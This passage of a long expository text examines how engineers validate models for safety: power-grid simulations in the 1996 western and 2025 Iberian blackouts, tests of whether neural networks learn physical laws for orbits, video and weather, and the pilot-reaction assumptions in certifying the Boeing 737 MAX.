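Once the Bonneville engineers knew how poor their data were, they and the other western utilities began to test the grid piece by piece. According to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), the western council required baseline tests of power plants, with updates every five years, and used the results to validate its models. Engineers typically change the setting of a voltage regulator or a turbine by a small step and compare the recorded response with the simulated one.

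Bonneville also started a project to test the whole grid in this way, with the same kind of step test used in the chemical plant. An operator would make a small step change in the current of the direct-current link, and a program would use the grid's response to calculate the damping, which the planning model had got wrong.

Engineers can also test plant models against ordinary disturbances. Synchrophasor monitors record voltage, current and their angles many times a second, with satellite timestamps. Engineers can feed the voltage and frequency recorded at a power plant into a model of that plant alone, then compare the predicted power output with the actual output. A mismatch points to that plant rather than to the whole grid. Huang, Yang and Kosterev (2008) used such recordings to adjust a plant model's parameters with an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that corrects its estimates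 with each new measurement.

At first, most of this work depended on the voluntary cooperation of utilities. In a review of North American outages, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory doubted that voluntary organisations could sustain it. After the 2003 blackout in the north-east, Congress made reliability standards enforceable. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these standards, and it has used the 1996 outages to explain why models need validating. The original versions of its standards MOD-026 and MOD-027 require owners of large generators to verify the models of their voltage and turbine controls every ten years. MOD-033 requires planners to compare the whole-system model with recorded behaviour, normally every two years. It sets no numerical limit on the error, so planners decide which differences are unacceptable.

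Loads have been harder to model. Western planners moved from a single formula to a *composite load model*, which represents the local wires and the several kinds of motor, electronic devices and heaters they supply, in proportions that vary by climate zone. But Kosterev (2013) warned that load models will never be as accurate as models of equipment that engineers control. Planners can tune a load model until it reproduces a past event, he wrote, but it predicts future behaviour "only in principle, and not in detail". One reason is that the response of some loads to a voltage dip now depends on when in the alternating voltage's cycle the dip begins.

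### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Nearly thirty years later, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes the investigation by a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators.

This time the voltage was too high. Long, lightly loaded lines raise the voltage, and operators hold it down by having generators or large coils absorb *reactive power*, the part of the power that flows back and forth without doing work. Spanish rules made wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when a plant halved its output, it also halved its absorption, and the voltage rose.

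In the half hour before the collapse, operators damped two episodes of swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. This left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, and with it 355 megawatts of generation. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) lists a further 727 megawatts lost near Badajoz nineteen seconds later, and 928 megawatts in several provinces a second after that. Each loss removed plants that had been absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and disconnected more plants. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was falling out of step with the rest of Europe.

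The panel could simulate this mechanism well enough to test what would have stopped it. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. They also showed that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step, because losing so many generators had too quickly weakened the spring (K in the swing equation), which raising the inertia M does not restore.

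The expert panel could not fully reconstruct how the cascade began. In the last minute, 208 megawatts of smaller wind and solar plants reduced their output or disconnected for unknown reasons. Net demand on local networks rose by about 317 megawatts, partly because rooftop solar panels switched themselves off. Operators had no measurements of most of these rooftop panels, so the experts estimated the losses with help from inverter manufacturers' data. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the causes of the Badajoz disconnections were still unknown when the experts published their factual report in October 2025. The monitors recorded 435.4 kilovolts at the time of the first Badajoz disconnection, but because of how they calculate and timestamp values, that reading could already include the effect of the disconnection. An engineer therefore cannot tell from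 it whether the voltage caused the disconnection or resulted from it.

According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the swings before the collapse are also only partly understood because Spain had too few synchrophasor monitors. The panel recommended a standard procedure for saving a common model of the European grid right after a major event. It also recommended permanent rules for sharing data, so that investigators don't have to negotiate access case by case.

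It is also unclear how much the swings mattered. The panel treats them as a precondition, not the direct cause, and a summary of its report by Science Media Centre Spain describes their exact role as unclear. Bialek (2026) focuses on the voltage, arguing that its rise was not unexpected and that the response was slow and inadequate, partly because operators switched the coils by hand and only ten conventional plants, few of them in the south, were providing dynamic voltage support. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) found that damping during the swings was close to zero, and that fewer voltage-controlling generators were scheduled that day than on any other day of 2025. Iberdrola and Endesa, utilities that own power plants whose conduct is in question, paid for that review, but the damping figure comes from recordings that others can check.

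A modeller could have made some errors in Spain by assuming that plants followed the rules. Several conventional generators fell short of the reactive power the rules required, and some plants had protection that disconnected them at voltages below the legal threshold. A simulation that assumed compliance would have kept those plants connected. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, show how to include such disconnections. For each possible event, they calculate the voltage at every protective relay and check whether it passes the relay's setting before the voltage controls respond. Their method needs the settings actually programmed into the relays, so someone has to read them.

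### Proving stability for a range of loads

In 1996 a planner could have required the grid to be stable for every plausible load formula, as in the remedy for the wet road. With load changes and the central program, damping in the Powertech simulations ranged from 8.1 to −3.2 per cent, so this requirement would probably have exposed the danger before the blackout. It would also have cost money, because operators would have had to send less cheap hydropower south on many days when the grid was safe. The utilities accepted a small cost of this kind in the summer of 1997, when they lowered a transfer limit by 150 megawatts because their model of the direct-current link was inadequate.

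Simulating a range of loads only helps with uncertainties that someone has put in the model, so it would not have revealed a relay with the wrong setting in Andalusia. Engineers found such errors in both blackouts because physical laws limited the possible causes. Given the recorded voltages, a plant that produced too little power must have had a different controller, setting or operator from the one in the model, and engineers could test the plant.

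Load models also have an advantage over most other models of people. The swings of 1996 took about four seconds each, and people did not switch off appliances in response. For a minute or so, planners can treat millions of people as motors and heaters whose owners do nothing. They can't do this over an hour, because owners of power plants respond to prices. EPRI notes that changes of market schedule at the top of the hour have contributed to swings in the Spanish grid in the past, and a model that covers such swings has to include the market.

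## Trained networks as models of orbits, video and weather

The engineers who corrected the simulation of the 1996 blackout could look for errors part by part, because each part stood for something in the grid, such as a converter, a dam or a district full of air conditioners. A neural network has no such parts, and nobody writes physical laws into it. It has millions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure changes in small steps to reduce the network's errors in predicting recorded data.

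The network may still come to follow a law, or it may predict familiar cases well without one, like the lookup machine that passes 120 multiplication tests. To find out which happens, researchers have trained networks on systems with known laws and then checked whether the networks had learned those laws.

### Orbits

Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton found the force that produces the ellipse, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For an undisturbed planet, both give almost the same forecast. When a spacecraft fires its engine, the ellipse fitted to its earlier path no longer applies. Newton's law is invariant under this intervention, meaning that it still gives the gravitational force, and an engineer only has to add the engine's thrust.

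Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits learns Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. Its R², a score on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999. Its mean squared error a hundred steps ahead was still roughly a thousandth of that of a rule that repeats the last known position.

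The network had 109 million parameters, too many to read a law from directly, so Vafa and colleagues tested how it generalised from a little new information. A physicist who knows Newton's law and sees a few of the forces on a planet can work out the rest. The researchers trained the network further on the true forces at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits in our solar system, but it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

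They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that reproduces the network's outputs. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out the distance, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). As a control, they gave a simple fitting method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search returned Newton's law for all five samples, so the search can find the law when a model's predictions follow it.

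Experiments with the board game Othello suggest an explanation. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves, and the networks' top predictions for the next move were almost always legal. When they trained such a network further to reproduce the board, it often misplaced pieces, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one. The network had kept as much of the board as its training task required, and the orbit task required predicting only the next position, not the force.

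Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own arbitrary symbol. The symbols did not show that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001, and the network learned this geometry only roughly, which makes it hard to calculate a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead. At first, small errors at each step built up until planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the network much better at recovering from its own errors.

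The remaining change was to the number of earlier positions the network could use. Liu and colleagues tested whether they could calculate a chosen quantity as a weighted sum of the network's internal values. When the network could use a hundred positions, such sums gave the ellipse's dimensions almost exactly (R² of 0.998) but the force only approximately (about 0.9). When it could use only two, they gave the force almost exactly (0.999).

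Two positions are enough because, for a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

The first two terms on the right continue the motion in a straight line at the current speed. The last term contains a, the acceleration due to gravity, which a network must calculate if it has only two positions. If it has a hundred, it can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

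So a transformer can contain Newton's force law. But Liu and colleagues limited the network's input to two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs no more. They also gave every sun the same gravitational strength. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the suns had different masses, which two positions would not reveal. The network with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, so selecting networks by prediction accuracy would have kept the one that fits ellipses. That is a serious problem for a safety proof, because that network would be wrong about the effect of the spacecraft's engine.

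### Video

Video generators predict how a scene will continue, so some researchers hope that larger ones will become general simulators of the physical world. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of this idea in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained their own generators on simulated films of coloured balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell in an arc. The generators had to produce the rest of each film from its first three frames.

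For balls with sizes and speeds inside the training range, more data and larger networks reduced the error. In the constant-speed films, the average velocity error fell from 0.022 to 0.012, close to the 0.010 obtained by measuring the original films in the same way. For balls outside the range, the same large network had an error of 0.427, about 35 times as high. Using a hundred times as much data or a network fourteen times as large did not reliably reduce this error.

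Kang and colleagues then worked out what the networks were doing instead of applying a law. They trained one on balls with speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, in the simulator's units, then gave it balls of intermediate speed. The generated balls tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the two groups. When the gap between the groups was smaller, most of the intermediate speeds came out right. Another network, trained only on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes reversed a slow ball's direction partway through the video. Kang and colleagues concluded that the networks imitated the nearest training example. Colour mattered most in determining the nearest example, ahead of size, speed and shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, a network turned a blue ball into a square, and colour prevailed over shape in all 1,400 tests that set the two against each other.

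New combinations of familiar things gave better results. Kang and colleagues built scenes from four out of eight kinds of object, giving 70 combinations. When the training data included 6 of these combinations, human judges found 67 per cent of the generated films of unseen combinations physically abnormal. When it included 60, they found 10 per cent abnormal. Training this way helps anyone who can list the objects in advance and film nearly all their combinations.

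These networks were small by later standards and were trained only on simulated shapes. Commercial generators train on huge collections of real video, but newer tests have also found them unreliable on basic mechanics. In *PISA Experiments* (2025), the models failed to reproduce even the path of a dropped object in most videos. In *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, video models did worse when the governing law changed within a scene, for example when a falling object lands and its speed at impact determines what happens next.

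The most detailed recent test comes from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Without State*. They gave nine current generators, among them Seedance 2.0, Wan 3.0 and MiniMax-H3, a picture of a ball on a track or above a set of deflectors, and compared more than 5,000 generated videos with a physical simulation. A rolling ball obeys, apart from small losses,

v² = v₀² + 2g(h₀ − h)

where h₀ and v₀ are its height and speed at the start. For a ball released at rest, this is the equation from the bouncing-ball proof, and it implies that the ball cannot rise above its release height. In the generated videos, balls rolled over 43 of the 49 humps that were higher than the release point, and the instruction to the model had mentioned only that the ball moves along the track under gravity.

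The generators kept the track's shape accurately, and their balls sped up in the dips and slowed on the rises. But a real ball's speed depends on its total drop since release, while the generated ball's speed depended mainly on the slope over roughly the last 0.07 to 0.74 seconds. On a long descent the generated balls therefore gained little speed, at most about a third of what the law requires. Li and colleagues also tried to fit a consistent law to the bounces in each generator's own videos, even an incorrect law such as one for a ball that is too soft. No fitted law described the bounces. The sequence of three bounces was correct in 12 to 24 per cent of videos from the three commercial models and in none of those from the open models.

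The strength of gravity in the model's videos also depended on their length, which matters for anyone who wants to plan with such a model. A fall took up about the same share of a clip whether the clip lasted three seconds or eight. For a given drop height, gravity is inversely proportional to the square of the fall time, so gravity should be about (8/3)² = 7 times as strong in a three-second clip as in an eight-second one. Li and colleagues measured ratios of 5.6 to 7.3.

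The second is that the models were more likely to show an outcome when the instruction named it. When the instruction said that the ball would come to rest in the tray, it ended up there in 98 to 100 per cent of videos for six of the seven models in this comparison. With a neutral instruction, arrivals fell by 33 to 96 percentage points. An engineer who asks a video model whether a robot's plan will put the cup on the shelf has to describe the plan, and may get a video of it succeeding even if it would fail in reality. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which video models used to evaluate robot controllers were biased towards success.

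All nine generators take their instructions before the clip begins. An *interactive world model* receives a new command at every step, as a video game does, so it is more like a plant model. It also has a harder task, because the predicted state has to be right at each step for the next command to have the right effect. Results from fixed clips don't settle how well interactive models do this, but the connection those clips lacked between one event and the next is what an interactive model would most need.

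### Weather

Trained networks have a better chance in weather forecasting. The data cover the whole globe over decades, forecasters have used the networks alongside equation-based models, and both kinds of forecast can be checked against the actual weather a few days later.

An equation-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and water move between them. Whatever leaves one box enters another, so the underlying equations conserve mass and energy, although turning them into a computer program can introduce small errors that need correcting. Many clouds and eddies are smaller than a box, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas and tune the coefficients against observations. Like the grid model of 1996, a weather model combines well-tested laws with rougher approximations.

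A learned model replaces the whole calculation with a network that predicts a later state of the atmosphere from the current one. It is usually trained on ERA5, a dataset from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that combines measurements with simulated weather. An equation-based model fills the gaps where observations are sparse, such as over oceans and deserts. The network therefore learns partly from weather that already obeys the equations, at least approximately.

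Forecasters score an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that differ slightly, by the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). It is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of forecasts (including each forecast paired with itself), and lower is better. If the wind turns out to be 50 km/h, an ensemble of 40 and 60 scores 10 − 5 = 5, and a single forecast of 60 scores 10. Leading learned models beat the ECMWF's equation-based ensemble on such scores averaged over the globe.

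A global average gives little weight to the most harmful weather. A cyclone covers a small part of the planet for a few days, so a network can score well overall even if it forecasts the cyclone badly. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which learned models often matched or beat the ECMWF's model at predicting a storm's path but consistently underestimated its wind speeds.

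Two later studies examined unprecedented events. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, studied forecasts of "gray swan" cyclones, which are physically possible but more extreme than the storms in the training data. Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied record-breaking extremes, for which equation-based models outperformed the learned ones. According to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), such evaluations have exposed substantial shortcomings and raised the concern that learned models succeed only in conditions well represented in their training data. That would match the results of Kang and colleagues, whose network mispredicted the motion of balls at speeds outside its training range.

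*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* reports a more favourable result from comparing three leading learned ensembles, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models had a larger relative advantage over the ECMWF's ensemble near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. This suggests that their good average scores do not hide a general weakness in storms.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because most of the 178 cyclones will resemble earlier ones, while a record-breaking storm by definition does not. The newer study also found that the operational models' storm intensities stayed close to those in ERA5, even after further training on the starting states of ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts. ERA5's coarse grid smooths out the strongest winds, so a network that reproduces its range of intensities will probably underestimate the worst storms.

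Weather can be unprecedented in one place or everywhere. Rain as heavy as Dubai's in 2024 had never fallen there before, but it may have fallen elsewhere, and a network trained on global data might carry the pattern over. Sun and colleagues call this *translocation* in a paper on that event, and contrast it with extrapolation. Forecasting a cyclone stronger than any in the global data requires extrapolation, and there the equations have a clear advantage. Air still carries momentum and condensing water still releases heat in such a storm. Only the cloud formulas might fail, because modellers tuned them on weaker storms.

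For a safety guarantee, the difference matters more than the average score. The statistical guarantee for the conformant brake model assumed that a new test comes from the same mixture of conditions as the old ones. Under that assumption, the chance that next year's strongest storm exceeds every storm of the past 40 years is 1 in 41, so those 40 years alone cannot support a guarantee of 99 per cent safety. A warming climate also breaks the assumption, because it makes record heat and rain more likely. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) raises the same difficulty for machines, whose rarest and most dangerous failures may never appear in a fixed set of training data.

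### Building the laws into the network

If a network doesn't learn a physical law in training, engineers can supply it. They can penalize the network during training whenever a prediction violates, say, conservation of energy. This makes violations rarer in cases like the training data but does not rule them out elsewhere. A stricter method is to design the network's calculation so that no input can produce a violation.

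An orbit shows what the strict version guarantees. Choose units in which G times the sun's mass equals 1. A planet at distance r with speed v then has an energy, per unit of its own mass, of

E = v²/2 − 1/r

At distance 1 and speed 1, E is −1/2. Because v² is never negative, 1/r must be at least 1/2, so the planet can never be farther away than 2. This holds for every network that can only output states with that energy, even an untrained one. With such a network, the planets that flew off to infinity in the experiments of Liu and colleagues would have stayed within that distance.

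They could still have fallen into the sun, because energy conservation allows any small distance if the speed is high enough. Conservation of angular momentum rules this out. Angular momentum is the distance multiplied by the sideways part of the velocity, and here it is also 1. Only a circular orbit at distance 1 has both this angular momentum and this energy. But neither law determines when the planet reaches a given point on the circle. A network that obeys both can still put the planet on the wrong side of the sun, so obeying them is not enough to guide a spacecraft there.

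Requiring a network to conserve energy assumes that the system is closed. A spacecraft that flies past Jupiter can gain energy relative to the sun, while Jupiter loses an imperceptible amount. A network that had to keep the spacecraft's own energy constant would rule out this manoeuvre, which real missions have used, and a proof about that network would not cover it. The designer has to know which quantity is conserved and which objects to include in the total.

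A network given general physical laws can sometimes learn a more specific one from data. According to Vafa and colleagues, Lemos and colleagues (2023) built Newton's laws of motion into a network, but not the formula for gravity, and recovered that formula from orbital data.

Video generators are harder to constrain in this way. To stop a ball at a hump that is too high, the program needs variables for the ball's height and speed, but a video generator produces pixels. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), current models reproduce regularities that usually go with physical behaviour but do not enforce the laws. The survey suggests building on three-dimensional scenes or joining the generators to simulation engines.

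Weather modellers can build such a hybrid more easily, since their equations already contain the right variables. Google's NeuralGCM, for example, calculates the large-scale motion of the air from equations and uses a network for smaller processes such as clouds. If a hybrid's network must add to one place whatever heat or water it removes from another, the totals stay correct, but the model can still predict rain in the wrong valley. In a storm stronger than any in its training data, the network still has to extrapolate, but only for part of the forecast.

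### What a capable agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem which suggests that agents, systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals, need a real model of the world to perform well. The networks that predict orbits without gravity and the balls that roll over impossible humps suggest that good performance doesn't require one.

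Their environment has a finite number of states. An action taken in one state leads to each possible next state with some fixed probability P. The agent receives goals made of up to n steps in order, such as "find the engineer, then report the fault", or a choice between two such sequences. It counts as competent if its chance of success at every goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues show that one can then calculate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

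√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The calculation works by offering the agent choices between incompatible goals. Suppose a robot has to use a door that sometimes sticks. It could be offered two goals, one met if the door sticks at most ten times in the next hundred attempts and the other met if it sticks more often. A competent robot chooses the more likely one. Repeating the offer with limits other than ten shows where the robot's choice changes, which reveals roughly how often the door sticks. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that fell well short of the competence the theorem assumes.

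The theorem is compatible with the results of Vafa and colleagues, because their orbit network had only one task, predicting the next position, and the theorem applies to agents that succeed at many different goals over many steps. It does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of that kind contain no information about the probabilities. So a broadly capable agent that carries out long plans has to contain a good predictive model, in the sense that its behaviour encodes the probabilities.

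Rare events are the weak point for safety. If an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one on goals of up to 101 steps, the error for an event with a probability of one half is at most 0.1. For an event with a probability of 1 in 100, the bound is 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent may be acting as if the event could not happen. Reducing that bound to 0.001 would take goals of about 40,000 steps. Richens and colleagues say that an imperfect agent need not learn the least likely transitions, and accidents are often among them.

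Their assumptions also exclude much of what safety specifications cover. The agent must observe the full state, the probabilities must stay fixed, and every state must be reachable from every other. A fatal crash violates the last condition because the agent cannot recover from it, and other people violate the second because they change their behaviour in response to the agent.

Even where the theorem applies, the extracted model isn't necessarily one that somebody can audit. The theorem's calculation gives a probability for every combination of state, action and next state. A flat with forty objects, each in one of ten places, has 10⁴⁰ states, so no expert could read the whole list. The list also doesn't include reasons for the probabilities, so nobody can tell which of them would still hold with a new floor or a heavier door. The guarantee that the list is accurate depends on the agent's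 competence, which people have to establish by testing the agent. Anyone who trusts the extracted model is therefore relying on those tests and the conditions in which they took place. By contrast, an engineer can read an equation such as v' = −b, ask where b comes from and measure it on a wet road without involving the controller.

Looking inside a network may help an auditor. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that video generators carry a readable internal signal of whether a scene is physically plausible, even when the videos they produce break physical laws. So an auditor who found the correct physics inside a network would still need to test whether its outputs follow it.

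In all the tests of orbits and rolling balls, the researchers could independently calculate what should have happened. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, distinguishes physical systems, where predictions can often be checked by calculation or simulation, from areas where people know the mechanisms only partly, as in much of science, and predictions have to be checked by experiment. There is no equation for the right answer for a network trained to imitate people either, so its designers can compare it only with what people have actually done.

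## The pilot reaction assumed in certifying the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people. On each flight, a control program repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor was giving a false reading.

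Boeing had considered what would happen if this program acted when it shouldn't, and concluded that the pilots would counter it. Its safety assessment therefore modeled the pilots as well as the aircraft. The pilot model was a few sentences long and came mostly from regulators' guidance.

### What MCAS does

The *angle of attack* is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Lift grows with this angle until the wing stalls. The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and at high angles of attack the engine housings push the nose up. Without a correction, the control column would become easier to pull back as the plane approached a stall, which certification rules forbid.

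Boeing's correction was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which turns the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tips down. Pilots use the same surface to *trim* the aircraft, turning it with switches on the control wheel until they no longer have to push or pull on the column. The column moves the elevator, a smaller surface at the stabiliser's rear edge. If the stabiliser is far enough out of trim, pulling on the column cannot hold the nose up.

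MCAS acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and the angle of attack was above a threshold. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS read only one on each flight. MCAS stopped if the pilots used their trim switches, but started again if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later.

Boeing's tests and calculations revealed the engines' effect during preliminary design, but the aerodynamic model underestimated the correction needed. Boeing first limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, out of a possible 4.2 degrees nose-down, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests showed that it needed more at low speed. Such changes are common, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, because an aircraft's behaviour near the stall is hard to calculate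 in advance. The flight tests included no comparable check on the assumptions about how pilots would react.

### From a reaction time to a single sensor

Manufacturers classify each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and failures with worse effects must be rarer. A major failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a hazardous one about once in 10 million. To classify an unwanted MCAS command, Boeing had to predict how the pilots would respond.

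*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), lists four of the assumptions Boeing used. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, and that this would take no exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to remove the extra force on the column, for example by trimming, and that they would carry out the emergency procedures they had memorised. Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with the guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

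The guidance also gave a time for pilots to respond. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, traces the calculation for MCAS. Pilots were assumed to need one second to recognise the problem and three more to react. In those four seconds the stabiliser, moving at 0.27 degrees per second, would move 1.08 degrees, which pilots were expected to overcome easily.

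The three seconds were originally a minimum delay for test pilots who knew a failure was coming. FAA guidance told them to wait that long after recognising the failure before they began to recover, so that tests would not make the aircraft look safer than it was. The JATR found that manufacturers seemed to treat the figure as the time within which an ordinary crew would respond correctly. It goes back to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and the JATR found no studies that supported it. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer response times, even for events the pilots expected.

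With these assumptions, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS command in normal flight as major. A major failure didn't require the formal analyses that trace how single faults lead to accidents, and the rating allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. KNKT estimated from the Lion Air crash that the MAX's sensors had failed about once in a million hours, which is rare enough for a major failure but ten times too often for a hazardous one. That estimate rests on a single event, so it is weak evidence of the true rate. The older record for 737s is 25 false stall warnings in more than 240 million flight hours, most of them due to these sensors. That is about one per 10 million hours, right at the limit for a hazardous failure.

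### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested the assumed reaction in a flight simulator. Engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, and pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and watched the nose drop. According to KNKT, the stabiliser was allowed to run to its limit and beyond before the pilots responded, and they could still recover by pulling on the column alone. The tests therefore covered a slow response to one command.

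The tests did not include the failure that would cause such a command. On the real flights, the false sensor reading also set off the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and produced messages that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in Boeing's tests did not experience these alarms, because Boeing had chosen to test the response to the stabilizer movement whatever its cause. KNKT suggests that the noise of the shaker could have covered the sound of the turning trim wheel, one of the cues Boeing expected pilots to notice.

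Repeated commands were also missing. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed them and judged them no worse than a single command, because they expected pilots to trim the aircraft back each time.

Accounts differ on whether Boeing simulated the larger movement. KNKT writes that Boeing simulated an unwanted command only up to 0.6 degrees, while the NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator after Boeing had raised the limit. The JATR found no documented safety analysis of any version of the MCAS software after the one that acted only at high speed. Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case and did not update the analysis.

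The pilots in the simulator also differed from those in the accidents, because a test pilot about to test a particular failure knows which failure is coming and what to do about it. The statistical guarantee for the car brake assumed that new cases resemble the tested ones, but a test pilot's response is a poor guide to what a surprised airline crew will do.

### What the crews did

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on the flight before the crash, but a different crew landed it safely. Together with the two crashes, that flight gives three crew responses to compare with the one assumed in certification.

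| | Response to the nose-down commands |
|---|---|
| Boeing's assumption | Correct response within 4 seconds, trimming away the force each time; emergency procedure from memory if the movement continues |
| Lion Air, previous flight | Pulled the column after 2–3 seconds; switched off electric trim after 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations |
| Lion Air 610 | Pulled the column in under 2 seconds; trimmed after 10 seconds, the next time after 8; never switched off electric trim |
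| Ethiopian 302 | Trimmed about 12 seconds after the first command began, and only partly; switched off electric trim soon after the second; it later came back on |

The Lion Air pilots reacted quickly, as Boeing expected, but they responded to the heavy control column by pulling back on it. On earlier 737s, pulling back also interrupts an electric nose-down trim command. Boeing had to disable that function while MCAS was operating, because otherwise a pilot pulling into a tight turn would have switched off MCAS's correction. Pulling back therefore no longer stopped the nose-down trim, and the crews didn't know this because Boeing, with the FAA's agreement, had left MCAS out of the flight manual.

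On flight 610 the captain kept control for several minutes by trimming the nose back up as MCAS pushed it down more than twenty times. He then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed. One MCAS command moved the stabiliser from 5.4 to 3.4 units on the trim scale, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. By the end he was pulling with 103 pounds of force, above the 75 the rules allow, and the aircraft was still descending.

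After that crash the FAA ordered airlines to add a description of the fault to the flight manual, with an instruction to switch off electric trim and leave it off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed switching off electric trim and did so. But the aircraft was still out of trim, and they had to keep pulling back to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, so the trim was probably on again. Five seconds later MCAS commanded the nose down for the last time. The NTSB took this sequence from the preliminary accident report, which does not explain why the crew acted as they did.

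Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced on the NG. But some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the Ethiopian first officer had not flown the NG before he started flying the MAX.

### What regulators changed

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said that manufacturers relying on an immediate and correct pilot response should consider every alert that could accompany the failure, on the MAX and on all other large airliners. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots, write those methods into its rules, and require cockpit systems that show crews which action comes first when several alarms sound together. The FAA and the industry had already reported jointly in 2002 that there was no way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB,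 described a gap between the assumptions used in certification and what the crews faced.

The JATR wanted assumed reaction times to be based on scientific studies that account for surprise, and manufacturers to justify the time they assume for each failure. It also asked for tests in which pilots do not react as assumed, for example by failing to trim.

Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the column. In its summary of the review, the FAA (2022) treats the single sensor, the repeated commands, the extent of the stabiliser's movement and the crew's response as separate safety issues, so how pilots would react still had to be considered despite the redesign.

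Congress passed a certification reform law in December 2020 that requires the FAA to make manufacturers assume realistic pilot response times when they assess significant design changes. In August 2024 the FAA finished revising its general rule on system safety, using recommendations from a 2001 working group that the JATR had urged it to adopt quickly. Under the revised rule, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe. But the rule contains no reaction times. Analysts still have to decide which failures would be catastrophic, partly by predicting what the crew will do, and Boeing had rated the MCAS failure two classes below catastrophic.

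### Design, oversight or modelling

One can object that none of this was really about modelling. Comparing the two sensors would have kept MCAS inactive on both accident flights, whatever the pilots did, because the readings differed by about 20 degrees on one flight and 59 on the other. Boeing instructed its engineers to remove a hazard, or protect against it by design, before relying on pilots. The cockpit message meant to report that the sensors disagreed didn't work on aircraft without an optional display, and Boeing postponed the fix to a later software update.

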